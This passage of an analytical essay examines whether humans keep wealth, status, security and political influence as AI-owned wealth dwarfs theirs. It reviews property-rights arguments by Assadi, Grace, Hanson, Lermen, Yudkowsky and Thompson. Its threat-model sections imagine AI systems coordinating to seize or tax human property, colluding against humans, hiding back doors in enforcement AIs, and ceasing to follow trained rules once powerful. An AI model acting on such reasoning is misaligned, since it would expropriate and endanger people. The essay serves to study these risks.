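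Relative poverty lines would also give strange results if the average included AI owners. According to the World Bank, the economists Tony Atkinson and François Bourguignon proposed that a person escapes poverty only if she can afford both physical survival and social inclusion, with the cost of inclusion set at a constant fraction of average income. The World Bank prefers a "weakly relative" line, which includes a minimum cost of inclusion because even in a very poor society a presentable shirt costs something. Suppose the line were half of all wealth, including AI-owned wealth, divided by the number of people. In the first worked example, the average person would fall below it after about 15 years, even though she would be more than four times richer than at the start.

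### Positional goods

Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) to explain why economic growth had disappointed people in rich countries. According to Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025), Hirsch meant something close to goods in fixed supply, such as old masterpieces, suburban land and leadership jobs. As people satisfy their basic needs, they start to compete for these goods. Some of the goods become crowded, as when a new suburb cuts an older one off from the countryside. Others go to the highest bidder. People compete for the best jobs by staying in education longer and longer, so they spend more effort pursuing the same number of posts.

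In 2006 the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift defined a positional good as one whose value to its holder depends on how much others have. Their examples include education, legal representation and means of political influence. A litigant's lawyer becomes less useful to her when her opponent hires a better one, even though the lawyer is as good as before. A smaller share can thus make a person's holdings worth less to her, even if the holdings do not change. Growth does not solve this problem. Brighouse and Swift say that giving some people more of such a good always means giving others less, in a passage quoted in Freiman's *Priority and Position* (2014).

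They concluded that levelling down does help somebody when the good is positional. If the best-educated applicants had less education, everyone else's would be worth more. But in *More on Positional Goods* (2004), a summary of the argument, Brighouse notes that many goods have both positional and non-positional value, so people can lose in the competition and still be better off overall. A graduate can have learned something useful even if her degree no longer gets her a job.

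Tyssedal argues that levelling down usually fails to achieve even its own aim. Suppose ten candidates compete for three good jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If the gaps in education shrink but the ranking stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. If the gaps disappear, employers have to choose in some other way, and seven people still miss out.

Who gets an indivisible good depends on how buyers rank in wealth, not on how large the gaps between them are. If three AI owners richer than any human want the three best paintings at an auction, no human gets one, whether the AIs are ten times richer or ten thousand times richer. A further fall in humans' share of wealth doesn't change that result. Energy is different because buyers can divide it, so people's portion keeps shrinking as their share of wealth falls. The outcome of the auction also depends on whether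 AI owners want paintings at all.

### How much people mind

People may also simply dislike being poorer than others. A simple formula helps in comparing the studies of this:

satisfaction = log(own income) − w × log(average income of the comparison group)

The comparison weight, w, is 0 for someone who cares only about how much she has and 1 for someone who cares only about the ratio of her income to the average. A person with a weight of 1 gains nothing when everyone's income rises by the same percentage.

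In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one question, respondents chose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, the respondent earns $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the second, the respondent earns $100,000 and others earn $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others. The first world is the better choice under the formula for anyone whose w is more than a third.

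In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) gave similar choices to 4,934 Americans and added a third feature, what other people think the respondent earns. Because people may not admit to vanity, the researchers asked respondents to predict the most popular answer and paid a bonus for correct predictions. The answers implied that people would give up 0.164% of their income to lower the national average by 1%, which puts w at about 0.16. They would give up 0.259% to have others think their income was 1% higher. Bottan and colleagues estimate that being richer than others matters to people at most about a fifth as much as being seen as richer.

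Answers to such questions change easily. When Bottan and colleagues asked people directly about their own preferences, without a bonus, the average respondent preferred to seem poorer. In *Status Buying Responses in a Survey of Students*, a large majority of American undergraduates first chose status over purchasing power, but this majority disappeared once the students learned more about health and social mobility in the two societies. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that people, judging by their actual choices, care more about real income than about rank. Migration from poor countries to rich ones fits this, since many migrants move from the middle of one society to the bottom of another.

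Other studies look at real incomes. Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) followed Americans between 1987 and 1994 and compared their happiness with average earnings in their local area, which he predicted from the area's mix of industries and occupations. The sample was 8,944 adults in couples, in areas of about 100,000 people, according to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Luttmer (2005)*. People with the same income were less happy where their neighbours earned more. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income, so w was close to 1. The effect was stronger for people who socialised more with their neighbours.

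Later research has not consistently found this effect. *Where the streets have no name* finds that local incomes make no difference to Americans' well-being after controlling for their own income. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) finds that richer neighbours are good for people within a ZIP code but bad across a wider metropolitan region. It notes that others' incomes affect people through public services, the cost of living and expectations about the future, as well as through envy or sympathy. Rich AIs that paid taxes could therefore benefit people by funding public services, even while they pushed up prices.

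Card, Mas and colleagues (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, told a random selection of University of California employees about a new website that listed everyone's salary, then surveyed them along with employees they had not told. Employees who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those above the median became no more satisfied. Nobody's pay had changed, so the information alone caused the dissatisfaction. But employees may also infer from a low salary that their employer is unfair or that they are unlikely to be promoted, and they could not infer either from a stranger's fortune.

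### Richer countries and happier people

The longest-running dispute is over whether people become happier as their country grows richer. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. One explanation is that people care about relative income, with w near 1. Another is that they get used to whatever they have, which would keep happiness flat even if nobody compared incomes.

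Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income about as steeply between rich and poor countries as between rich and poor people in the same country. That implies a w near 0, because if comparisons with compatriots mattered much, satisfaction would rise less steeply between countries than within them. Satisfaction also rose with growth in several countries, though not in the United States. Easterlin and his colleagues replied in 2010 that happiness rises and falls with the economy in the short run, but countries that grow faster over ten years or more do not gain more happiness.

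The United States still fits Easterlin's pattern. According to *Can money buy Americans happiness?*, median household income has risen 26% since 1996 after inflation, while the share of people who call themselves "very happy" has fallen by more than nine percentage points. A fall that large must have other causes as well, because comparisons with other people could cancel the benefit of growth but would not normally reverse it if everyone gained equally.

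Among individuals, happiness tends to rise with income, even at high incomes. AEI's *Does money and economic growth buy happiness* describes a 2023 study by Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers in which happiness kept rising with income for most people. For about a fifth, it stopped rising at around $100,000, perhaps because money can't relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as bereavement and depression. The data cover incomes only up to about $500,000 a year. They also can't separate the effect of having more money from the effect of having a larger share, because someone who earns $400,000 has both more money and a higher rank than most people.

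The estimates of w therefore run from about 0 to about 1. The table applies the formula to the first worked example after 38 years, when people are 43 times richer and total wealth is about 4,100 times larger. It shows how much a person's own wealth would have to increase to feel as good as this change, if nobody else's wealth had changed.

| Comparison weight (w) | If people compare themselves only with other humans | If they also compare themselves with AIs |
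|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 times richer | 43 times richer |
| 0.16 | 23 times richer | 11 times richer |
| 0.5 | 7 times richer | a third poorer |
| 1 | no change | 99% poorer |

If people compare themselves only with one another, growth leaves them better off unless w reaches 1. If they also compare themselves with AIs, they start to feel poorer once w exceeds about 0.45. The right-hand column assumes that average wealth grows as fast as total wealth. If the number of AI owners grew as quickly as their wealth, the average would rise much less. None of the surveys tested gaps nearly this large, so the table is better evidence that the comparison group matters than of how people would feel.

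### Whether AIs would be a comparison group

No published study seems to have tested whether people compare their wealth with that of AI systems. The closest evidence is about which other people they compare themselves with. *Where the streets have no name* reports an experiment in which Americans were much more likely to compare their incomes with those of family, friends, coworkers and people their own age than with those of people on their street, in their town or in the world. Card and colleagues found that most new visitors to the salary website looked up people in their own department. David Hume had noticed the pattern by 1740, writing that a common soldier envies his sergeant more than his general.

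An AI owner would be further removed from most people than a general is from a soldier. Its wealth would probably consist mostly of data centres and factories rather than a bigger house next door. Some institutions already own far more than any ordinary person, and this makes few people feel poor. Harvard's endowment of more than $50 billion is one example. The findings of Bottan and colleagues suggest the same. If people mainly want their acquaintances to think them rich, AI-owned wealth threatens them only if it changes how those acquaintances see them.

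This could change if AI systems became colleagues or companions with money of their own. The pay experiment, in which people below the median were unhappier and people above it were no happier, suggests that the effect could then be large. If people came to see AI systems as peers, and all of those systems were richer, every human could drop below the median at once. AI-owned wealth could also matter indirectly by making a few humans very rich, because other people do compare themselves with those humans. But the present evidence favours the left-hand column of the table.

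### Which parts of welfare depend on the share

Comparisons matter much less for some goods than for others. In Solnick and Hemenway's survey, people cared most about being ahead in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about having more holiday than others. Bottan and colleagues found no sign that people want their car to be safer than other people's, apart from wanting others to think it safe. People even preferred to have classmates with better grades, perhaps because an educated society benefits everyone. Most of the benefit of free time, safety, comfort and medical care therefore seems to depend on how much of them a person can afford.

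Health has some competitive value too, as Brighouse and Swift point out, because healthy people compete better for jobs. That value should fade in an economy where hardly anyone works for a living. The end of wages would also remove much of the competition that makes education positional today, and people would value learning mainly for its own sake.

Esteem depends on a person's share of wealth, but mostly on her share of the wealth that humans own. People can keep rankings that exclude machines. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still compete with each other for the title. Honours that go to whoever pays most are harder to reserve for humans. If a museum names its new wing after the largest donor, an AI owner can get the honour by giving more than anyone else.

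Legal disputes are harder to fence off, because a person cannot always choose her opponent. Economists often describe such contests with a formula named after Gordon Tullock:

chance of winning = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here x and y are what the two sides spend, and m measures how strongly spending affects the result. Suppose a person and an AI owner start with equal wealth, their wealth grows as in the first worked example, and each spends the same fraction of it on a lawsuit in which both sides have equally good arguments. After 38 years the AI owner is about 2,000 times richer. Even if the person has better legal advice than any lawyer can give today, her chance of winning is 0.05% if m is 1 and 32% if m is 0.1.

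The value of m depends largely on the courts. Money matters less if judges limit how long each side can argue, or if advice becomes so good that paying for more adds little. It matters more if a rich opponent can keep appealing until the other side runs out of funds. In such disputes, people would need fair rules more than further growth in their own wealth, because if m is large enough, no realistic increase could make up for the gap.

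Attention is another good that humans and AI owners might both want, and its supply is fixed by the number of waking hours. Each person owns her own attention, an advantage people lack with sunlight. If AI owners paid to reach human audiences, people could charge more for listening, but those who needed to buy attention, such as a new musician or a small charity, would be worse off. If all owners spent the same fraction of their wealth on advertising, then after 38 years humans could buy about 1% of the attention for sale, though they would still have whatever attention their friends and families gave them for free.

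## Whether a small share is safe from seizure

If AI owners tried to take human wealth by force, people's safety would depend on how their defences compared with the attackers' strength. No court could limit that strength in the way it can limit a rich litigant's spending on a lawsuit. People could therefore become richer and less secure at the same time.

In *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes reasoned that one man's power hinders another's, so the only power that counts is the excess of one over the other. In *Leviathan* (1651), he listed riches among the means of acquiring more power, and compared the growth of power to a heavy object that moves faster the further it goes.

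Hobbes wrote that even the weakest man is strong enough to kill the strongest, and that anyone who builds or plants something valuable should expect others to join forces and take it. This shared danger gave everyone a reason to accept a common ruler. An AI owner with backup copies in several places would be much harder to kill, so it might see less need for a ruler that also protected humans.

### Fighting from a weak position

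The formula for lawsuits also applies to armed conflict. The survey *The theory of contests* sets out its simplest form, in which each side's chance of winning is its spending divided by total spending. If humans and AI systems in the first worked example spend the same fraction of their wealth on fighting, humans' chance of winning equals their share of wealth. That chance falls from 95% at the start to 1% after 38 years, even though humans are then spending 43 times as much as they did at the start. If the formula uses the square of each side's spending, the chance after 38 years is about 1 in 10,000.

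The poorer side can sometimes gain ground, however. In *The Paradox of Power*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991) argued that poorer contenders have good reason to put more of their resources into conflict, and that the richer side gains only when conflict is decisive enough. He thought this helped to explain why political systems redistribute income from the rich to the poor.

In a simple version of this model, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. All output goes into a common pool, which the two sides split according to the contest formula. If humans hold 1% of all resources, their best plan is to put everything into fighting. AI owners put in less than a tenth of what they have, because they would lose too much output by fighting harder.

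| How strongly spending affects the result (m) | Humans' share of output, starting from 1% of resources |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.9% |

In the model, humans gain ground unless m is above about 3.7. But the model favors humans by assuming that the winner cannot eliminate the loser and that people can turn all their wealth into fighting strength. A retired population whose factories and armies ran on AI might own 1% of all wealth but control far less than 1% of usable force.

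The chance of victory might also depend on the difference between the two sides' resources, not their ratio. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, finds that such a conflict can end in peace, submission, insurgency or war. Economic growth can then endanger the weaker side even if its share of wealth never falls. Suppose humans have one unit of force, AI owners have two, and humans have a 27% chance of winning. If both sides' forces grow tenfold, the gap grows from one unit to ten and humans' chance drops to 0.005%.

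Fighting wastes resources whoever wins. In the simplest model of a contest, two equally strong sides competing for a prize each spend a quarter of its value, so together they use up half of it. Both would do better under rules they could trust.

### How law could protect the weak

Robin Hanson thinks such rules are humanity's best protection. His 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values* compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she looks for low prices, people she likes and safety from theft and violence. She gains nothing if the locals are weak or stupid, and she doesn't much care how they answer surveys about their values. Hanson concludes that people should worry less about robots' values and more about whether robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans.

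In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson later proposed strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts. If everyone came to rely on these contracts, later generations would hesitate to break them, because doing so could unravel contracts in general.

The researcher Katja Grace at first doubted Hanson's argument, then worked out why he might be right. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, she describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must persuade a majority to break that promise at the same time, and the others may punish the person who asks. Even if the robbery succeeds, the new majority is smaller and has shown that robbing minorities works, so its members have to wonder who will be robbed next. Neither obstacle depends on human nature, but Grace notes that compassion and conformity also help keep the peace among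 people, and that AI systems might have less of either.

### Assadi's argument

Guive Assadi extends this reasoning to AI systems that own property. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that such systems would depend on secure property as much as people do. He explains in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that property lets people use a house without searching for an empty one every night and gives a restaurant's owner a reason to run it well. AI systems that earned wages, invested and traded with one another would want the same benefits.

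If AI owners seized everything humans had, each of them would have to ask whether its own property might be taken next. They would work and invest less, leaving less for any of them to buy. Owners who foresaw this would leave human property alone, even if they could take it easily and needed nothing from people. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, assume in their case for AI property rights that AI systems will still want to buy human labour.

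Assadi's main historical evidence is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and suppressed private trade. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%. But Russia was fighting a civil war in the same years, so seizure can't explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who did most of the work, whereas AIs would be taking it from people who no longer worked.

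Assadi's other example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterwards. Dividing Alaska's wealth among all other Americans would give each of them about $3,000. American households own more than $150 trillion, so the seizure would leave other Americans worse off if it reduced the value of their own property by even 0.7%.

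The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that other Americans are in much the same position as Alaskans, but working AIs would differ from idle humans. The AIs could agree to take the property of anyone who produces nothing without fearing for their own. Assadi replied that today's useful AI will one day be obsolete and will still own what it has saved, so a rule that lets anyone rob the idle is bad for every owner that expects to become idle.

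This reply assumes that AI keeps improving. A final, unbeatable generation of AI systems would not have to fear becoming obsolete. Assadi answered that such systems might still depend on weaker ones, which could strike or demand higher wages after seeing what happened to humans. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could instead seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi suggested that the weaker ones might destroy their computers first, though neither could say how easy that would be.

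### When seizure pays

Assadi's argument comes down to a comparison. Seizing everything people own benefits AI owners as a group if

human wealth > cost of human resistance + loss of trust among AI owners

The loss of trust is the fall in the value of AI-owned wealth once its owners start to fear being next.

As the human share falls in the first worked example, seizing it matters less to AI owners, but so does any army people could pay for. People's ability to resist may not weaken quite as fast, because saboteurs can destroy far more than they own. Assadi notes that insurgents often inflict heavy losses on much stronger opponents, and that computers are easier to damage than land. Still, if AI owners learned to protect their computers, the safety of the human share would depend almost entirely on trust.

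A small loss of trust could cancel the gain from seizing all human wealth. Suppose AI owners value their assets at 25 times what those assets pay out in a year, and resistance costs them nothing. The last column shows how much each owner's yearly risk of losing everything would then have to rise to cancel the gain.

| Years | Human share | Human wealth compared with AI-owned wealth | Extra yearly risk that cancels the gain |
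|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 35% | 1 in 47 |
| 30 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 1 in 500 |
| 40 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1 in 3,900 |
| 50 | 0.09% | 0.09% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 60 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 in 210,000 |

On these assumptions, dilution makes people safer. After 20 years, AI owners would leave human wealth alone only if they were quite worried about one another, but after 60 years very slight worry would be enough. This holds only if robbing humans alarms other AI owners as much when humans own almost nothing as it did when they owned a quarter of everything. If other AI owners paid less attention to the robbery as humans became less important, the loss of trust would shrink along with the amount to be gained, and dilution might not help at all.

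The inequality also treats AI owners as a single group. After 40 years, an AI with 1% of all AI-owned wealth could increase its fortune by 64% by taking everything humans owned. If the theft reduced the value of all AI-owned wealth by 1%, this AI would bear only a hundredth of that loss. It would therefore profit from robbing people unless other AI owners stopped it. Assadi thinks they might, since the theft would threaten the system they all rely on. Human safety would then depend on whether AI owners were willing to police one another to protect people who could offer little in return.

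Filan raised the possibility of a chain reaction, in which one seizure makes the next more likely. He imagined that each AI has a 0.5% chance of attempting a seizure. If a hundred AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is 39%, and with a thousand it is over 99%. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

### A line around AI property

AI owners would have little reason to fear a seizure if they knew that only humans would lose property. The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen makes this objection in *On owning galaxies* (2026). He accepts that many AI systems might respect one another's property, as countries often do, because fighting would leave them worse off. But he argues that humans would not be part of that arrangement. He thinks that property depends on force and that human property titles are only entries in government databases.

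Grace had already identified this as the main weakness in the case for law. A clear division between humans and AIs would make it easier to form a majority, because each AI could guess which side the others would take. It would also give the AIs a natural place to stop. After robbing the humans, they might see no other group so obviously different from the rest, and so have little reason to expect another robbery.

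Assadi doubts that AI systems would divide the world this way. Most possible divisions between groups never lead to war, and coalitions might mix humans with AIs or set some AIs against others. He points out that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach but does not rob him. The two share a legal system, though, and Amazon's managers and customers are people like the ice cream seller. Assadi also argues that denying AI systems rights would sharpen the division, just as slavery sharpened the division between enslaved and free people in Rome and Haiti.

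American history offers some support for Lermen and Grace. The United States took most of its territory from Native Americans while settlers' own titles remained fairly secure. In 1865 it abolished slavery without compensating slaveholders, who had counted enslaved people as billions of dollars of property, and investors went on building railways and factories. Abolition was just and the taking of Native American land was not, but in both cases other owners had little reason to think their property would be taken next.

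Grace suggests blurring the line between humans and robots, with many kinds of robots and human-robot combinations, ties of trade and friendship between them, and one set of laws for all. People who held their wealth in the same funds as AI owners would be harder to single out. Laws that forbid AI systems to own property sharpen the line. They protect the human share as long as people can enforce them, but if enforcement fails, humans and AI systems will already be divided into owners and non-owners.

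### Tasmania and the Cherokees

Assadi says the colonisation of Tasmania in the nineteenth century is the clearest case he knows of a total seizure that made sense for those who carried it out. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and its small population had lost many technologies. British colonists took the land, killed many of the inhabitants and moved the survivors to a settlement on a smaller island, where most died.

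In terms of the inequality, the colonists stood to gain a whole island, and the resistance they faced was damaging but weak. They lost almost no trust in one another, because nobody thought taking Aboriginal land threatened a farmer's title from the Crown.

Assadi thinks humans would be in a better position than the Tasmanians were, because the gap in ability between Tasmanians and Europeans was enormous from the day they met and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. He argues that the Tasmanians had no government that the colonists could have negotiated with. Historians have questioned this, because a colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded the surviving groups to leave, apparently with promises that the government did not keep. Assadi also describes the Tasmanians as practically extinct, but thousands of people today identify as Aboriginal Tasmanians and trace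 their descent from the original inhabitants.

The gap between humans and AI systems could eventually become as wide as the one in Tasmania. Assadi accepts this but expects humans and AIs to have shared one property system for a long time by then. The history of the Cherokees suggests that sharing a system may not prevent seizure. They adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one, and they had treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. President Andrew Jackson's government still pressed ahead with removing them, and the army forced most Cherokees out in 1838.

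Assadi considers this policy irrational as well as cruel. Other Native nations learned from it that American promises were worthless, which made later wars longer and more expensive. But the nations that lost trust were Native, like the Cherokees. A similar seizure of human wealth would alarm other humans, who could do little about it, but might not alarm AIs that own property.

Conquerors have often let some of the people they conquered keep their property. Assadi mentions that members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and that some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. But the conquerors needed local rulers to help them govern, while AIs that own wealth might not need human help with anything.

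### One system, or many that act as one

If only one AI matters, it also has no reason to fear being next. Assadi concedes that property rights would help little in that case. He puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software, at 5% to 10%.

Assadi bases this partly on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. In the model, the pace of progress depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if that number is above one and fizzles out if it is below one. Assadi thinks the number for recent AI research is about as likely as not to be above one. He lowers his estimate because an explosion would happen too fast for anyone to build many more chips, and because AI systems would have to generate all their own data.

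He also expects AI to enter the economy gradually because its abilities are uneven. His example was a system that could solve olympiad problems but not book a flight. AI agents now do both, so the example no longer holds, though other gaps may last longer.

Many AI systems could act as one if each fully trusted the others to keep their agreements. They could then agree to take human property and nothing else. Assadi replies that even rational parties fail to agree when they can't verify each other's strength or can't bind their future selves. Exchanging source code would not solve this, because neural networks are hard to interpret. Two parties could build a "treaty bot" together, an AI designed to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

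Filan thinks AI systems could still have much better ways to build trust than humans have. They could examine one another's training records, or simulate a partner to see how it behaves. Assadi answers that some AIs would probably lack the best methods, and those AIs would still fear being robbed next. But a promise to rob only humans may be easier to believe than most promises, since everyone can see whether a victim is human.

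Assadi told AXRP that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be between 5% and 10% if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they did not. These figures are his guesses, not estimates from a model, and they imply that property rights would remove only about half the risk.

### Small costs

Great wealth would not necessarily stop AI owners from taking human property, according to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. He imagines AI systems surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce their income by about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. This is equivalent to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion, which he could easily afford but would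 not necessarily hand over.

If AI owners lose nothing by taking human property, they gain by taking it, however little it is worth to them. A falling human share therefore protects people only if AI owners would lose something by taking their property, such as trust.

Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that trade would save people. The principle of comparative advantage is that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But this assumes that both countries will go on existing, and it does not show that people's work is worth more to an AI than the land and sunlight that keep them alive. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the price of their hay.

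Yudkowsky's argument depends on AI systems having no wish to keep people alive. A human body uses about 100 watts, so by his figures everyone could be sustained on 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI owner with even a slight preference for human survival could easily supply that. Yudkowsky agrees, but says the outcome then depends on the AI's preferences and hardly at all on its wealth.

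The writer Scott Alexander replied to Lermen that AI systems might respect human property because their developers succeed in training them to obey the law. Human property would then be safe even if seizing it were profitable. Lermen answered that the rules companies now write for their models are mostly meant for chatbots, and that training a model to follow rules does not give it a motive to keep following them once it has the power to break them. If Alexander is right, a shrinking share matters much less for security, because people's safety depends on AI owners' goals rather than on what those owners could gain from seizure.

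### Taxing instead of stealing

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson models an AI that cares nothing for people and wants what they own, and concludes that it would often stop short of taking everything.

In his example, an AI wants zinc that belongs to humans. If governments can punish theft at an acceptable cost, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move their production to a rival's territory, so the AI takes only part of the zinc. If people have nowhere to go, a patient AI still leaves them enough to make further production worthwhile, much as a long-lived dictator taxes his subjects instead of ruining them.

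Write S for what the AI gets this year if it takes everything, s for what it gets in each later year from people who have lost the will to produce, and T for what it gets each year from taxing them. With a discount factor of d, the AI prefers taxation if

d × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose an AI can either seize 100 units now and get 20 a year afterwards, or tax 60 units every year. It chooses taxation if it values a unit next year at least half as much as a unit now (d ≥ 0.5). Thompson expects an AI that can live indefinitely to be far more patient than that.

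Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could then produce just enough to live on and refuse to make more unless the AI paid in advance. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, so it might pay. He concludes that full predation happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI puts little value on the future.

All these protections except punishment depend on people producing something the AI wants. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligence would have better uses for its time than making zinc. Yudkowsky disputes this step. The argument also fits poorly with full automation, in which people live on what they own. If an AI seizes a robot factory from its human owner, the factory keeps running. The AI would get 100 units every year instead of 60, so s would equal S and the left side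 of the inequality would be zero. Taxation would then be no more attractive than theft, however patient the AI was.

Patience could even make an AI more tempted to seize the factory, because a patient AI would place more value on the factory's future output. But it would also care more about the risk of losing its own property later. In Thompson's model, then, a retired population has little protection beyond punishment and has to rely mostly on AIs' fear that their own property would be seized next.

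### Taking a part

AI owners could take part of human wealth rather than all of it. According to an account that Assadi repeats, the Mongols planned to kill the population of northern China and turn the land into pasture, until their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead. Taking a part provokes less resistance than taking everything, and it may frighten other owners much less.

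Suppose that after 38 years, when human wealth is about 1% of AI-owned wealth, seizing all of it would cost AI owners 5% of their own wealth in lost trust. They would lose more than they gained. But if the loss of trust rises with the square of the fraction taken, seizing a tenth of human wealth would cost AI owners 0.05% of their wealth and gain them 0.1%. If they did this once a decade, after about 66 years people would have half as much as they would have had without the seizures.

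Taxes can be high without making other owners feel unsafe. Assadi himself describes property in the Nordic countries as extremely secure, although their taxes are high. Britain kept enforcing ordinary contracts while it charged severe estate duties. Other owners' fear of being next therefore does little to protect humans from a tax that falls mainly on them, especially one that AI owners know they will never pay.

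Changes in general rules could have the same effect without mentioning humans. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AI systems voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They might subsidize oxygen for everyone already alive who needed it, while anyone born later would have to buy it at the market price. The same reader suggested that high inflation could wipe out old savings. Inflation would ruin people who relied on pensions fixed in money, though it would not affect land or shares.

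Governments can also force people to sell. Before Jackson, President Thomas Jefferson hoped that Native Americans would take up modern farming, need much less land and trade the rest for tools and training. Assadi describes this as a partly coerced sale and thinks it was economically rational for the United States, though not necessarily just. Under a similar policy, people in an automated economy might receive the full market price for their land and still never afford to buy it back.

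Giving AIs rights would also cost humans some of their wealth. Under Assadi's proposal, people could own land, data centres and the companies that build AI systems, but not the AI systems themselves. Much of an AI company's value comes from what its models will earn, and the models would be free to keep their wages. Assadi hopes developers would train them to hand over most of those wages. He also suggests a compromise in which developers keep a partial stake in each AI they create.

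Lermen worries that a far more intelligent AI could persuade people to sign away their property in a contract they didn't understand, and that a court might find the contract valid. Other AI owners would have little reason for alarm if the trick worked only on humans. Strict enforcement of contracts, which Hanson recommends as people's best protection, would then help the AI keep what it had gained.

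## Political standing when human labour and wealth count for little

Taxes and general laws can take wealth from people while every property right stays in force, so people's security depends partly on who makes the laws. Only humans vote today. If that remained true while the human share of wealth fell to 1%, it is unclear how much political influence people's votes would give them.

### Equal rights and unequal influence

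The philosopher John Rawls distinguished between having a liberty and being able to use it. Two people may have the same right to travel even though only one can afford a ticket. Rawls accepted that the worth of most liberties would vary with wealth, but he made an exception for political liberties such as voting and standing for office. He argued that a just society must also protect the "fair value" of these liberties, so that equally able and motivated citizens have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and winning office, whether they are rich or poor.

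In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls explained the exception by saying that the political process has limited space. A parliament has a fixed number of seats and can pass only so many laws, so people with more money can crowd out those with less. When his neighbour gets richer, a poor man remains as free to worship, but he may have less influence over elections. Political influence is therefore a positional good. Rawls doubted that raising the incomes of the poor would be enough to protect their influence, so by his standard people could become 43 times richer and still lose the fair value of their votes.

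Rawls was writing about citizens with unequal wealth. AIs that own wealth but cannot vote would be more like foreign donors, whom American law bars from funding election campaigns. A similar ban on AI donors would not cover assets that an AI controls but a human legally owns, because the human could make the donations.

In *Property and Political Power*, the philosopher Rutger Claassen calls whatever an owner has beyond the cost of a socially accepted standard of living "discretionary property". Its owner can invest it, including in politics. Claassen imagines a world of two people who both have enough to live on, one much richer than the other. The richer one can buy political power and will eventually dominate the other. Claassen concludes that political equality requires a limit on the ratio between the largest and smallest fortunes, as well as giving everyone enough. He admits that it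 is hard to say what the limit should be.

Money can influence politics through lobbying, campaign donations, think tanks, newspapers or threats to move investment abroad. Donors and politicians don't need an explicit bargain, which would be corruption, because a politician can guess what a donor hopes for. Claassen compares this with France before the Revolution, when the crown sold posts in the courts and the army, and buyers could resell them or give them as part of a dowry. The revolutionaries of 1789 tried to separate property from public power, but he thinks the separation has always been fragile.

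Growth would leave people with more wealth to spare, because a population 43 times richer would need only a small part of its wealth to live on. But AIs would by then own 99 times as much wealth as humans and have few living expenses. The simplest contest formula would give people a 1% chance of winning a political dispute, the same as for an armed conflict. That figure is probably too low for politics, because a campaign can reach every voter it could persuade long before it has spent all its money.

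### Who gets their way in American politics

The best-known evidence that wealth brings political influence comes from a 2014 article by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They examined 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes in American policy. They compared the views of middle-income people, people near the top tenth of incomes and organised interest groups, then checked whether each change happened within four years.

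Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income Americans had almost no effect on US policy when the analysis accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. The government adopted a proposed change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent Americans supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did.

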